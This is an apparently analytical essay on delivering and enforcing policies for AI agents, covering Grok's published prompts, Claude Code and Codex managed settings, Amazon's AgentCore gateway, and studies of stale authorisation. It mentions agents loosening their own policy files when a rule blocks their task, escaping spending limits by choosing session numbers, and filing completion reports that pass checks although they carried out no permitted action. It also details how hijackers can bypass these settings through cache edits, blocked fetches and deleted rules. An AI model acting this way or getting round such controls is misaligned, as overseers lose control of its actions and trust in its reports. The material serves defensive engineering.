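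xAI then blamed different lines. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the sentence about offending politically correct people appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI updated its GitHub page by hand, so the page contained whatever an employee had last uploaded, which could differ from what the servers were using.

Automatic publication would remove that delay but not the whole problem. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the published files as templates, which software fills in when Grok runs. Other software can add text afterwards, as happened in July. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of some tools and do not apply to customers who reach its models through their own software. Even a complete prompt would not have revealed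 the change in training that made ChatGPT sycophantic.

Asking the chatbot for its prompt worked in February, but the answer isn't proof either, because a model can invent text or leave some out. Willison pointed out that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, might have responded to such requests by searching the web and returning the published prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. Its answer would then match the published text even if it was running different instructions.

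Most companies publish no system prompts to compare. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of eight companies, only Anthropic and xAI published them for their leading models. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but an edit like the one in May would immediately make that copy outdated.

The retailer can do better with its own agents because it controls the software that sends the prompt to the model. That software could send in signed reports, as a car's units do under Uptane. Each report would contain a hash of the fixed instructions in a finished prompt and the identifier of the model that answered. The retailer's customers would still have to trust the software that made the reports.

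## How Claude Code, Codex and AgentCore deliver policy changes

In the Grok incidents, nothing outside the model enforced the instructions. Three products for businesses each have an enforcement point outside the model, and an administrator can change what it blocks. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands, usually on a developer's computer. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running any kind of agent in Amazon's cloud.

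Claude Code and Codex check the policy on the developer's computer, so the policy has to reach that computer. Someone who controls the computer or its connection can interfere with the policy. AgentCore checks the policy at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

### Claude Code's four sources of policy

Suppose the retailer wants to stop its developers' copies of Claude Code from reading a file of customers' addresses. It can impose this rule through what Anthropic calls managed settings. These override a developer's own settings, except in a few cases where the developer's stricter value still applies.

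Managed settings can come from four sources, which Anthropic ranks in this order:

1. Server-managed settings, which an administrator enters in a web console and Claude Code fetches from Anthropic's servers or from a gateway the company runs.
2. Device policies, which the company's device-management software installs in the operating system.
3. A settings file in a system directory.
4. A part of the Windows registry that the user can edit.

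By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of the settings in the others, so an administrator can easily switch off a policy by accident. If the retailer's device policy contains 30 prohibitions and an administrator later uses the console to choose a default model, the console becomes the source and the 30 prohibitions stop applying. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped.

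Someone who hijacked the administrator's account could do this deliberately. The retailer can configure Claude Code to merge the sources, which combines their lists and applies the strictest value of each lock. But Claude Code reads that setting from the highest-ranked source, so the hijacker could remove it.

A few settings take effect from any administrator-controlled source, whatever its rank. They include a list of forbidden tool servers and some locks on the sandbox, the operating-system restrictions on which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's list of these settings doesn't include ordinary permission rules, such as the one protecting the address file.

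### From the console to a running session

Only an Owner or Primary Owner of the organisation's account can change the server-managed settings. Anthropic describes no second approver, so one person's change can reach every developer. The console checks the settings for errors, but an owner can save them despite a warning. The check can lag behind the newest release and flag valid settings.

Claude Code checks for policy changes every hour during a session and applies most of them without a restart. If the checks from different sessions are spread evenly across the hour, such a change reaches a running session in 30 minutes on average.

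Polling also spreads a faulty change gradually. Six minutes after an owner saves one, about a tenth of the running sessions have it. If the owner then restores the old settings, those sessions won't get the correction for most of an hour unless their users restart.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether an owner can release a change to some users before others. Server-managed settings apply to everyone in the organisation, according to the guide to those settings, but according to the general guide to managed settings, Enterprise customers can give each group its own. An owner who can't set them by group has to try the change on a test machine before releasing it to everyone.

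Some changes take effect only at the next launch, including a new default model and the removal of an environment variable (a named value set outside a program for the program to read). If an owner delivers a variable by mistake and then deletes it, sessions already running keep it. An owner can also set a minimum version of Claude Code, but this only prevents outdated copies from starting, so a developer who leaves a session open for weeks can keep using an old version.

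### Changes that need the developer's approval

The settings can make developers' computers run commands, such as an audit script after every file edit. Anyone who hijacked the settings could run their own programs on all of those computers. In interactive sessions, Claude Code therefore asks the developer to approve settings that run commands, reroute its traffic or weaken its sandbox. If the developer refuses, the program closes, so they can't keep working under the old policy.

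For some settings, whether Claude Code asks before accepting a change depends on the new value. It accepts an instruction to turn off telemetry, the usage data it sends to Anthropic, without asking, but it asks about any other value for that setting.

The approval step has gaps that a hijacker could use. Automated runs can't show an approval dialog, so they apply the new settings for that run without one. Permission rules don't need approval, so he could apparently delete the rule protecting the address file, and most running sessions would drop it within the hour. He could also change an organisation's written instructions to Claude. These needed approval until version 2.1.260, but Anthropic now exempts them because they are text for the model and Claude Code still checks its permissions. Those checks don't help when the same hijacker can loosen the permissions.

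Approval can also hold up a legitimate change. When a developer signs in for the first time, all the new settings wait if any of them needs approval. Running sessions seem to work the same way. If an owner adds an urgent prohibition and a new script together, the prohibition may therefore wait until each developer is back to approve the settings. Sending the prohibition first would be safer.

Anthropic's audit log records the account and device behind each change, with references to the old and new values, so the retailer can find out what to restore. The settings have no documented version numbers. The retailer restores an old policy by saving its text again, and a hijacker can bring back a retired policy the same way.

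### Starting without the current policy

Claude Code saves a local copy of the settings (a cache) after a successful fetch. At the next start, it applies the cached settings immediately and fetches the current ones in the background. If that fetch fails, it warns the user and keeps using the cached settings. Anthropic mentions no expiry date for them in the default setup, so someone who can keep blocking the fetch may be able to keep the computer on an old policy indefinitely.

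On a computer with no cached settings, Claude Code can start a session before server-managed settings apply. If the developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings. If they take longer, it opens the session and applies them when they arrive. In other startups, it doesn't wait. If the fetch fails, the session runs without server-managed settings, although any device policy or settings file still applies. Temporary machines that start with an empty disk would run this risk at every startup.

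Someone who controls only the network probably gains little from this. Claude Code normally fetches its settings over an encrypted connection to the same internet address it uses to reach the model, so it would be hard to block only the settings requests. Blocking the whole address stops the agent from working. This protection follows from how Claude Code connects, and Anthropic does not promise it.

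Someone who controls the computer can edit the cache to change the policy until the next successful fetch, and can also make that fetch fail. Anthropic calls server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and warns that users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights. It recommends device policies for stronger enforcement.

Some sessions miss the settings by accident. Claude Code fetches the settings of the organisation that owns the credential it signs in with, and a company's developer account for Anthropic's API is a separate organisation from its Claude subscription. If the retailer's overnight jobs use a key from the developer account, the settings in the subscription's console don't apply to them.

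### Failing closed at startup

An owner can turn on `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to prevent sessions from starting on old or missing settings. Claude Code then waits at startup until it has fetched fresh settings, and exits if it can't. The request also includes an instruction for proxies (servers that relay traffic) not to answer with a stored copy.

Claude Code caches this setting with the rest. At the next start, it reads the cached setting before contacting the server, so it won't continue until a fetch succeeds. A failed fetch leaves the setting in the cache, so an outage can't disable it. Claude Code removes it only after fetching settings that no longer include it.

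If the setting is stored only in the cache, a new computer doesn't have it yet, and anyone who deletes the cache removes it. The retailer can also put the setting in the device policy, where Claude Code applies it even when server-managed settings take precedence.

If the settings service goes down, nobody can start a session, and the owner can't send out a correction because Claude Code would have to fetch it from that service first. This may add little downtime for a company that reaches the model through the same address, since the agent can't work without that connection anyway. It adds more if only the settings service fails. New sessions also exit at startup if the owner saves settings in which every entry is invalid.

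The hourly fetch fails open, so a developer who started work before the connection failed can continue under the old policy until the session ends.

Anthropic can also require that Claude Code start on Team and Enterprise logins only if it has the current settings or a "recent" cached copy. Anthropic doesn't define "recent".

### Why some cached values wait for the server

Server-managed settings can include a proxy address, an extra certificate authority to trust, or a sign-in credential. Claude Code uses these values for its own connections, including the one that fetches the settings.

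Suppose someone edits the cache on a developer's computer to add his own proxy and certificate authority. If Claude Code applied these values at startup, it would request its settings through his proxy, and his certificate would let him impersonate Anthropic's server. He could then return his own policy, containing the same proxy and certificate. Claude Code would save it as the current policy, and the same thing would happen at every later start.

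Claude Code withholds cached proxy, certificate, address and credential values until the server has confirmed the settings for that session. If the fetch fails, it continues to withhold them. Most other cached settings, including prohibitions, apply immediately.

A company whose computers can reach the internet only through a proxy has to specify the proxy elsewhere, such as in the device policy. Claude Code doesn't withhold values from that source. The precaution also doesn't cover a developer's own environment. If a developer has pointed Claude Code to a different model provider there, Claude Code doesn't fetch the server-managed settings, so they can't undo the change.

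### Rules that Claude Code can't read

Claude Code checks each policy entry separately, so one typing mistake doesn't discard all the other rules. How it handles a mistake depends on what the entry controls, because ignoring every mistake would silently remove a misspelt prohibition.

| What Claude Code can't read | What it does |
|---|---|
| One permission rule | Skips it, reports it and applies the rest |
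| A lock with a single restrictive value | Applies the restrictive value |
| The whole list of prohibitions | Also withholds the permissions that go with it |
| The minimum version of Claude Code | Ignores it |
| Every server-managed setting, with no strict fallback for any | Applies none of them and leaves the cache unchanged |
| A settings file that isn't valid JSON, the required format | Refuses to start |

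Withholding the permissions is a sensible precaution because an administrator may have granted broad access expecting the prohibitions to narrow it. Ignoring an unreadable minimum version prevents a typing mistake from shutting out every developer, but it also lets older copies start, and copies before version 2.1.282 lack the strict treatment of locks and prohibitions.

As an exception, Claude Code starts without the settings file's rules if the operating system denies it access to the file. An administrator could easily trigger this by accident, since making the file readable only by administrators would switch off the policy for ordinary developers.

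A readable rule can still cover less than its author intended. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against the download program curl that matches the command only in the form Claude usually writes it. To restrict network access, Anthropic recommends the sandbox, which doesn't depend on how a command is worded.

### Codex's managed requirements

In Codex, administrators can set requirements, which users can't override, and defaults, which users can change during a session. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, requirements from OpenAI's cloud service take precedence, followed by those from a device policy on macOS and then those from a system file. Codex combines these sources field by field, so if the cloud requirements don't include a setting, the value in the device policy applies. Setting one option in the cloud therefore doesn't discard the rest of the device policy, whereas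 in Claude Code it can.

Command rules in the requirements can forbid a command or make Codex ask before running it, but can't allow it. When several rules match, the strictest applies. So a hijacker can't use such a rule to permit a dangerous command, but he can delete a cloud rule that forbids it.

Administrators can assign different requirements to different groups, but Codex applies only the first group rule that matches a user. For example, a developer may belong to both the contractors' and payments groups. If the contractors' rule comes first and restricts only file access, Codex does not apply the payments rule, which requires approval for commands.

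Codex also caches its requirements. According to a copy of its source code on a third-party site, the cache expires after 30 minutes, and Codex refreshes it every five minutes while running. At startup, Codex uses an unexpired cache without contacting the server. OpenAI's documentation says requirements apply immediately once an administrator saves them, but this code suggests that a new session can start with requirements up to half an hour old.

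OpenAI gives conflicting accounts of what happens when the cache has expired and the fetch fails. According to its documentation, Codex continues without the cloud requirements. Someone could then remove the cloud policy altogether by blocking the network, which is worse than freezing it. According to comments in the source code, Codex fails closed for Business and Enterprise accounts and won't load its configuration. A company can check how its version behaves by disconnecting a test machine from the requirements service for more than 30 minutes and then starting Codex.

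If the code is right, a network failure blocks new Codex sessions within half an hour. An administrator's mistake that makes the requirements unreadable has the same effect, because Codex rejects the new file and can use the old cache only until it expires.

Codex signs its cache, but the protection is weak because every copy of the program contains the secret key used both to sign the cache and to check it. OpenAI wrote in a February 2026 note on the code that the aim was to prevent "unsophisticated tampering". A determined user could build a version of Codex without the check.

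Changes probably don't reach a Codex session that is already running. In *Add cloud-managed config layer support*, OpenAI developer joeflorencio-openai (2026) described cloud-managed configuration as a snapshot that the new code did not reload during use. The five-minute refresh appears to update only the cache for the next start. The documentation states that Codex reads changes to device policies at the next launch.

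### AgentCore's gateway

Amazon Web Services' *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a policy engine that holds the rules and a gateway that intercepts the agent's tool requests and checks each one against them. AgentCore never sends the rules to the agent.

The gateway allows a request only if some policy permits it, and one prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The retailer could lower its cap by adding a prohibition on refunds over $50, without removing the rule that permits $500. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, changes take effect within a few seconds.

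This table shows the extra exposure if the retailer's 20 refund agents received the $50 cap on each product's schedule.

| Product | When the cap reaches a running agent | Extra exposure |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | After a few seconds, here five | $750 |
| Claude Code | At the next hourly poll | Up to $540,000 |
| Codex | Probably at the next start, here after eight hours | $4,320,000 |

An attacker can't freeze the policy by cutting the agent's connection to the gateway, because that would also cut the agent off from its tools. The attacker would have to interfere inside Amazon's systems. This protection depends on the payment service accepting requests only from the gateway.

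Administrators can first run a new rule in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them. AgentCore then counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. AWS treats a count that stays at zero as a sign that the rule won't block current traffic. For the retailer, a zero could instead reveal that the refund cap was mistyped as $5,000, since the intended $50 cap should change many outcomes.

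The gateway has a similar mode for the whole policy engine, in which it enforces no policy. AgentCore still logs the decisions it would have made, so someone who hijacked an administrator's account could switch off enforcement without leaving a gap in the log. To detect this, the retailer would have to monitor which mode the gateway is in.

### When a policy change ends a session

AgentCore also has temporal policies, which consider what the agent did earlier in the same session. For example, they can require an approval before a sale or limit the total an agent pays out. When an administrator adds or updates one, AgentCore invalidates the engine's active sessions under temporal policies, because their recorded history no longer matches the rules. The next request in such a session fails with an error, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS's *Temporal policies*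 describes this invalidation only for changes to temporal policies. Ordinary policies consider only the current request, so they have no history to invalidate.

Ending the session prevents the agent from relying on an approval given before the change, but the new session also starts with no record of what the agent has already spent. Suppose the retailer limits each session to $1,000 in refunds, and one copy has paid out $900 when the retailer lowers the limit to $500. In its new session, the copy can pay out another $500, but under the old limit it could have paid only $100 more. If all 20 copies are in this position, the stricter limit allows $8,000 more in refunds than the old one would have. The retailer could avoid this by having the payment service keep its own daily totals.

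The same problem affects rules about sensitive information. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives the example of a healthcare agent that may not send messages outside the organisation once it has read a patient's record. After a policy change, the new policy session does not show that the agent has read a record. If the application keeps the same conversation, the model still has the patient's details and the rule no longer stops it from sending them, so the application has to clear the conversation too.

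### Storage the agent cannot write to

A coding agent normally runs with its user's permissions, so it can change any file the user can. If its policy is in one of those files, a malicious instruction on a web page could lead it to loosen the policy before taking a forbidden action. It might also loosen the policy without an attacker, if a rule prevented it from finishing its task. In 2025 some coding agents could change their own settings, and vendors have since restricted this.

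Codex uses the operating system to confine its commands, which by default can write only in the folder the developer is working on. Claude Code's settings file is in a system directory, where changes normally require administrator rights. Claude Code ignores its lowest-ranked policy source, the part of the Windows registry that users can edit, if an administrator has supplied any other policy.

An administrator can accidentally undermine these arrangements. If the settings file is a link, Claude Code follows it, even to a file outside the system directory. It displays a warning but still applies the policy. If the link leads to the developer's own folder, the agent may be able to edit the policy there. If the developer runs the agent with administrator rights, the agent can edit the file even in the system directory, unless a sandbox prevents it.

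AgentCore keeps the policy on a different system from the agent. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that an organisation must treat the model as an untrusted actor, because it doesn't reliably distinguish commands from data. Keeping the policy on a separate system isn't enough to protect it, though. If the retailer gave its refund agent a credential that could also update policies, the agent could still raise its own cap.

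AgentCore lets the calling application choose session numbers, and each new number restarts the temporal limits. An agent that could choose its own number could therefore escape any limit on its total refunds. Within AgentCore, a signed token carries the number between components, and the agent can't alter it. If the retailer runs the agent elsewhere and calls the gateway directly, the retailer has to assign the number in software that the agent doesn't control.

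## Experiments on rules that change in the middle of a task

AgentCore's gateway checks each request as it arrives, but the agent may have planned that request much earlier. Suppose a copy of the refund agent reads the policy at 10:00, finds a $500 cap, decides on a $400 refund and asks a manager to approve it. At 10:10 the retailer lowers the cap to $50. The manager, who hasn't heard about the change, approves the refund at 10:20, and the agent requests the payment at 10:21.

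Programmers use the term "time-of-check to time-of-use problem" for cases where a fact changes after someone has checked it and before someone relies on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presented the first study of this problem in language-model agents, using a benchmark of 66 tasks. Lilienthal and Hong tried rewriting prompts, monitoring the checked data for changes, and fusing tools. Together, the three defences cut the rate of vulnerable runs only from 12 to 8 per cent.

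An agent's authority can also shrink without anyone editing its policy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue after the software has authorised it under epoch 41. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit under the same written policy, and the epoch rises to 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as already approved would still place the order.

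### When to check permission

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) compares three times at which software can check an agent's permission. Checking once, at the start of the task, is simple, but the agent keeps its original permission throughout and would pay the $400. Checking at every access catches the change but can stop a task halfway, perhaps after the agent has told the customer that the money is coming. Checking just before delivery keeps a forbidden result from the user but wastes the work that produced it.

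Tallam mainly considers agents that retrieve and combine information, where withholding the final report can still prevent harm. A refund agent pays out money before its final report, so the retailer needs a check at each payment. Earlier checks are still useful because they save the agent from preparing refunds that the payment service will reject.

Tallam wants organisations to choose deliberately when new rules take effect instead of accepting their software's default. The right choice depends on the task. An agent summarising last month's complaints could reasonably finish under the rules it started with, but one paying refunds could not.

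### Agents with an old copy of the policy

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu et al., 2026) measured what happens when a policy reverses during a task. Teams of two, four or eight agents prepared an action, such as sending a protected record to a particular recipient. The current policy permitted the action in half of the 240 evaluations and forbade it in the other half. The researchers compared agents that used a cached copy of the old policy, agents that reread the current one, and agents that reread it and then had to pass a version check.

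| How the system handled the change | Wrong actions, out of 240 evaluations | Permitted actions completed, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cached policy | 120 | 0 |
| Reread the current policy | 1 | 120 |
| Reread it, then checked the version | 0 | 83 |

Agents that used the cached policy got every case wrong. This follows from the set-up, because an agent that obeys an outdated rule does what the retailer has just forbidden and refuses what it has just allowed. Rereading the policy corrected all but one case.

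The version check stopped that last wrong action, but it also blocked 37 permitted ones. It required each proposal to identify the exact action and show which policy version and source material it was based on. Only 170 of the 240 proposals did this correctly. Many of the blocked agents had therefore made the right decision but filled in the accompanying details wrongly.

The harness can avoid some of these errors by recording the version itself when it gives the policy to the model. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, found that some models copy version numbers unreliably. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, miscopied the number in 43.7 per cent of its proposals, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B did so in 36.5 per cent. The Qwen and Gemma models copied it accurately. Some unsafe actions passed the version check because a miscopied number sometimes matched the new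 version. When the harness supplied the number, no unsafe action passed.

A version check also can't produce the action that the new policy permits. In a second experiment, with four models arranged in five teams, Zhang and colleagues submitted outdated proposals to the check. It blocked every wrong action, but the agents completed none of the 120 permitted ones. They still completed none after the researchers told them what was wrong and gave them one chance to correct it. Agents that reread the policy before writing their proposals completed all 120. The models in the paper date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might make better use of a second chance.

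Suppose the retailer restores the $500 cap as version 9, but a copy of the agent still working from version 8 turns down a valid $400 claim. Rejecting that decision as out of date doesn't pay the customer, so the harness has to give the agent the new policy and have it decide again. The retailer shouldn't rely on the agent's own report to find such cases. In the runs without a second chance, the agents carried out none of the permitted actions, yet every final report passed the researchers' check for a completed task.

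Agents can't be relied on to reread the policy on their own. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models 18 tasks in which some fact behind their permission could change. The prompt stated the authorisation rule, but when nothing alerted the models to a change, all five usually completed the task without valid permission, even when one of their tools would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised completions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

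A notice helps only if the model gets another turn before the action takes effect. In tests with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the rules changed after the model's last turn. A check that Santos-Grueiro added blocked 28 writes that LangChain would have carried out without permission.

### Permissions that nobody withdrew

A permission can go out of date because the thing it applies to has changed. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, a paper from a different research group, sets two conditions for the component that carries out approved actions:

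- Once someone withdraws a permission, the component must not accept it.
- Once the target has moved past the version for which someone gave the permission, the component must not accept it either, even if nobody has withdrawn it.

The researchers tested these conditions on DSH, a prototype agent system from DeepSeek. In the first session, an agent read a protected file and asked for approval to overwrite it. While that request was pending, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version of the file. The first request was then approved. DSH confirmed that the user, the file, the type of operation and the version of the permission were in order, but it didn't check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version.

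The same gap could make the retailer pay twice. One copy of the agent might be waiting for approval of a $400 refund when another copy settles the same complaint. The approval is still valid and $400 may still be under the cap, but the retailer no longer owes the customer anything.

Of the eight live runs the researchers planned, three failed during preparation and only one released a valid approval for a file that had since changed, so the live evidence comes from a single run. The researchers then tested a corrected version of the dispatcher that compares the file's current version with the approved one. In 300 constructed cases, it blocked all 160 outdated writes and carried out all 140 valid ones, including 100 that someone had approved again after the change. In 4,000 simulated runs, the original dispatcher overwrote newer work 1,502 times and the corrected one never did.

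An expiry time on the approval would not have solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short limit rejects requests that a reviewer takes time to consider carefully, and a long one leaves time for someone else to edit the file.

Checking only the target's version would leave the opposite gap. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent prepares a software release, and the owner then revokes the only approval for that release. The release files haven't changed, so a check of their version passes and the release goes ahead.

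Checking the approval and the target separately isn't enough either. Suppose a manager approves a refund for an order at revision 7. The order changes to revision 8, and she approves a refund for that revision too, but then withdraws only the second approval. A check for any active approval finds the first, and a check for any approval that names the current revision finds the second. Both checks pass, although no active approval covers the current revision. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to satisfy every condition.

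### Changes that make no difference

The corrected DSH dispatcher scored perfectly partly because the test counted every change to a file as a conflict, which is what a version comparison detects. But many changes are harmless. For example, if the retailer lowers the cap from $500 to $50 while a $30 refund is waiting, both versions permit the refund, but a strict version check rejects it.

Zheng and colleagues measured this drawback for 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role. They paired changes that made a planned action unsafe with changes that did not, and applied both kinds to a real database. All three guards in the table blocked every unsafe action under the conditions they covered.

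| What the guard compared | Actions blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|
| One version counter for the whole system | 100% |
| The version of the item concerned | 80% |
| The actual conditions for the action | 0% |

For a refund, the last guard would check that the amount is within the current cap and that nobody has already refunded the order. It would allow the $30 refund and stop the $400 one. But it protects only against hazards that its listed conditions cover. The researchers added five hazards outside those conditions, and all five got past it.

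The retailer could combine the two methods. An outdated version number would trigger a new check under the current policy instead of an outright rejection. The $30 refund would pass that check, and a reviewer would have to recheck anything the written conditions don't cover.

### Why the check and the write must be one step

Even a correct check can fail if anything happens between the check and the action. Suppose the payment service compares version numbers just before it pays:

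1. The service reads the current policy version. It is 7, which matches the version on the $400 refund.
2. Version 8 takes effect and lowers the cap to $50.
3. The service records the $400 payment.

Moving the check closer to the payment narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The check and the write have to form a single step that no other change can interrupt. If version 8 takes effect before that step, the numbers don't match and the service refuses the refund. If it takes effect after, the refund was valid when the service recorded it.

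A database can do this with a conditional write, which records the payment only if the policy version is still 7. It can also lock the policy record until it has written the payment, which briefly delays version 8.

Zheng and colleagues compared separate checks with conditional writes by forcing a change between the check and the write. When the software checked first and wrote separately, 45.5 per cent of attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same rate as with no check. Conditional writes produced no unsafe writes under the listed conditions. They were also fast, with median times of 0.10 milliseconds for a version comparison and 0.19 milliseconds for a check of the actual conditions.

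This is harder when one system holds the approval and another makes the payment, because a single database instruction can't cover both. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action, and the payment system must use it up in the same step as the write. In tests on a desktop computer and cloud machines, the full set of checks added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

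An outside bank may not support such reservations. In that case, only the retailer's own decision to send the payment can be indivisible, and the bank can continue processing requests it received before a revocation.

### A budget that several agents share

A policy can stay the same while the facts it depends on change with every action. Suppose the retailer also limits total refunds to $10,000 a day. It has paid out $9,950 when two copies of the agent each propose a $50 refund for a different customer.

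| Step | Event | Total paid that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy A reads the total and finds that its refund fits | $9,950 |
| 2 | Copy B reads the total and finds that its refund fits | $9,950 |
| 3 | Copy A pays its customer | $10,000 |
| 4 | Copy B pays its customer | $10,050 |

Each copy applied the current policy correctly to the total it read. Both refunds have valid policy version numbers, so checking those numbers wouldn't reveal a conflict. Comparing the versions of the orders wouldn't either, because the refunds concern different orders. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this stale authorisation, which means acting on a permission after the facts behind it have changed.

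The paper presents MasuGate, a prototype that keeps the policy check and the resulting change together. Each tool's builders declare which shared facts, such as a team's budget, a policy reads and an action changes. MasuGate then runs actions that touch the same budget one at a time and lets unrelated actions run simultaneously.

In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Uncoordinated checks let about 80 through. Cedar, the policy language that AgentCore uses, did no better when the calling program supplied the current total and made the transfer after receiving the decision. MasuGate allowed exactly 50. A policy engine can evaluate only the figures it receives and doesn't control what happens to the budget afterwards, so this isn't a fault in Cedar.

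Other arrangements also allowed exactly 50 transfers. One put a single lock around every operation, which is simple but makes unrelated operations wait for each other. When each operation took ten milliseconds and the work was spread over 16 budgets, the system completed 53 operations a second with the single lock and 86 with MasuGate. A hand-written database transaction was slightly faster than MasuGate, but it puts the policy in the program code, so changing a rule means changing that code.

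Waiting for a manager's approval makes the problem worse, since other agents can use up the budget in the meantime. MasuGate can check the budget again after the manager approves, but in a test with a competing request for each budget, the second check invalidated every pending approval. It can instead reserve the money when the request goes to the manager, which preserved every approval. The retailer would still have to compare the refund with the current cap before paying, since reserving $400 from the daily budget doesn't mean version 8 allows a $400 refund.

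MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every change to the budget goes through it. A technician who corrects the total directly in the database, or another program that pays refunds by a different route, could bring the error back.

### How often the timing would matter

In *Deny Without Disabling*, the policy had changed in every evaluation. The 120 wrong actions therefore show how an outdated policy affects an agent's decisions, but not how often a deployed agent would use one. The retailer's 20 copies make about 864,000 refunds a month. If the policy changes twice a month and each copy has one refund in progress each time, the changes interrupt 40 refunds a month, or one in 21,600.

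Long approval queues would raise that number, and so could an attacker who learns that the cap is about to fall. The attacker could submit many large claims that need a manager's approval, hoping the agent decides them under version 7 and pays them later. The daily total causes problems more often because it changes with every refund, so two copies can conflict whenever the retailer is close to its limit.

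A constructed scenario isolates the cause of a result. Zheng and colleagues applied different guards to identical proposals, so differences in the models' behaviour couldn't explain the results. But the designers also decide how often agents conflict and which facts can change. MasuGate's procurement test used a script with no language model, and sent half of the work to the same few teams and items. After a refusal, a real agent might retry, split a purchase or choose another supplier, which could increase or reduce the conflicts.

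Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories, all since resolved, for three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, it had remained usable after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. These cases confirm that the flaw occurs in real products, but advisories include only what someone found and reported, so they don't show how often it occurs either.

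Tallam describes a related failure that involved no attacker. A company's production platform was supposed to confine each user's session to one workspace. When it failed to set up that restriction, it silently continued with the user's general login, which gave the session wider access. The engineers changed it to reject the request instead.

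## What an agent can still do after its permission is revoked

An agent that rereads a changed policy can carry on under the new rule, but sometimes the retailer wants its agents to stop altogether. Suppose the retailer discovers at 10:00 that someone has hijacked its refund agents, and it revokes their permission to pay. Every refund after that loses the retailer up to $500, because no cap applies any more.

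Refunds can still go out if the payment service hasn't received the revocation yet, because it will keep accepting the agents' tokens. They can also go out if an agent handed a refund to another system before 10:00, because that system can complete it without the agent.

### How speed multiplies delay

To save time, a payment service may check tokens without contacting the server that issued them, but it will then accept a revoked token until the token expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) derives a limit on the damage. An agent that performs v actions a minute with a token that lasts L minutes can perform at most v × L actions after the revocation.

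Short-lived web certificates also reduce L, but v matters just as much. In the last minute of a token's life, a person making one request a second can make 60 unauthorised requests, while software making 10,000 requests a second can make 600,000. A refund agent that pays one refund a minute can pay up to 60 refunds on a 60-minute token, so 20 copies of the agent can pay up to 1,200 refunds, worth $600,000.

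Parakhin's alternative is to limit how many times an agent can use a token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, also proposes this. Each token is good for n actions, after which the agent must ask the permission server for another. If the retailer revokes the agent's permission after it has used k of those actions, it can still perform the remaining n − k, but the server will refuse it a new token. The agent can therefore perform at most n actions after a revocation, which happens when the revocation comes just after a renewal and k is zero. A faster agent uses up its token sooner but has the same limit.

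If each copy checks its permission every 10 uses, it can pay at most 10 more refunds after revocation, so the 20 copies together can pay at most 200, worth $100,000. The table compares several limits and shows what happens if the hijacker speeds the agents up to one refund a second.

| Limit on each token | Refunds by 20 copies, at one a minute each | Refunds by 20 copies, at one a second each |
|---|---|---|
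| 60 minutes | 1,200 | 72,000 |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 6,000 |
| 50 uses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 uses | 200 | 200 |

At the normal speed, a five-minute token is safer than a 10-use token, but it becomes much more dangerous if the agents speed up. A 10-use token is riskier when agents are slow, because a copy with little to do overnight could still have unused refunds in the morning. The retailer can set both limits and end the token at whichever comes first.

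### What the simulations add

Parakhin took the idea from computer processors, which keep local copies of data and need rules for discarding a copy once another processor has changed the original. A token is a copy of a permission that someone may have withdrawn. Parakhin simulated four ways of discarding tokens, measuring time in ticks. In the main scenario, one agent performed 100 actions a tick and lost its permission at the start.

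| Method | Actions after the revocation |
|---|---|
| The token lasts 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| The agent checks its permission every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| The server notifies the agent, which takes 5 ticks | 500 |
| The agent needs a new token after 50 uses | 50 |

Parakhin's central result is a 120-fold reduction, from 6,000 actions to 50. This follows directly from the chosen numbers, since an agent that performs 100 actions a tick can take 6,000 actions with a token that lasts 60 ticks, but only 50 with a token limited to 50 actions. At one action a tick, the same tokens would allow 60 actions and 50, which is hardly an improvement.

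In a scenario with ten slower agents at a bank, tokens with 60 uses allowed an average of 32 unauthorised actions, and tokens lasting 120 ticks allowed 30. The timed tokens did well partly because the revocation came at tick 100, when they had only 20 ticks left. In a third scenario, limiting uses instead of time reduced unauthorised actions 184-fold. The timed tokens lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation ran for only 300, so they never expired, and a longer simulation would have produced a larger ratio.

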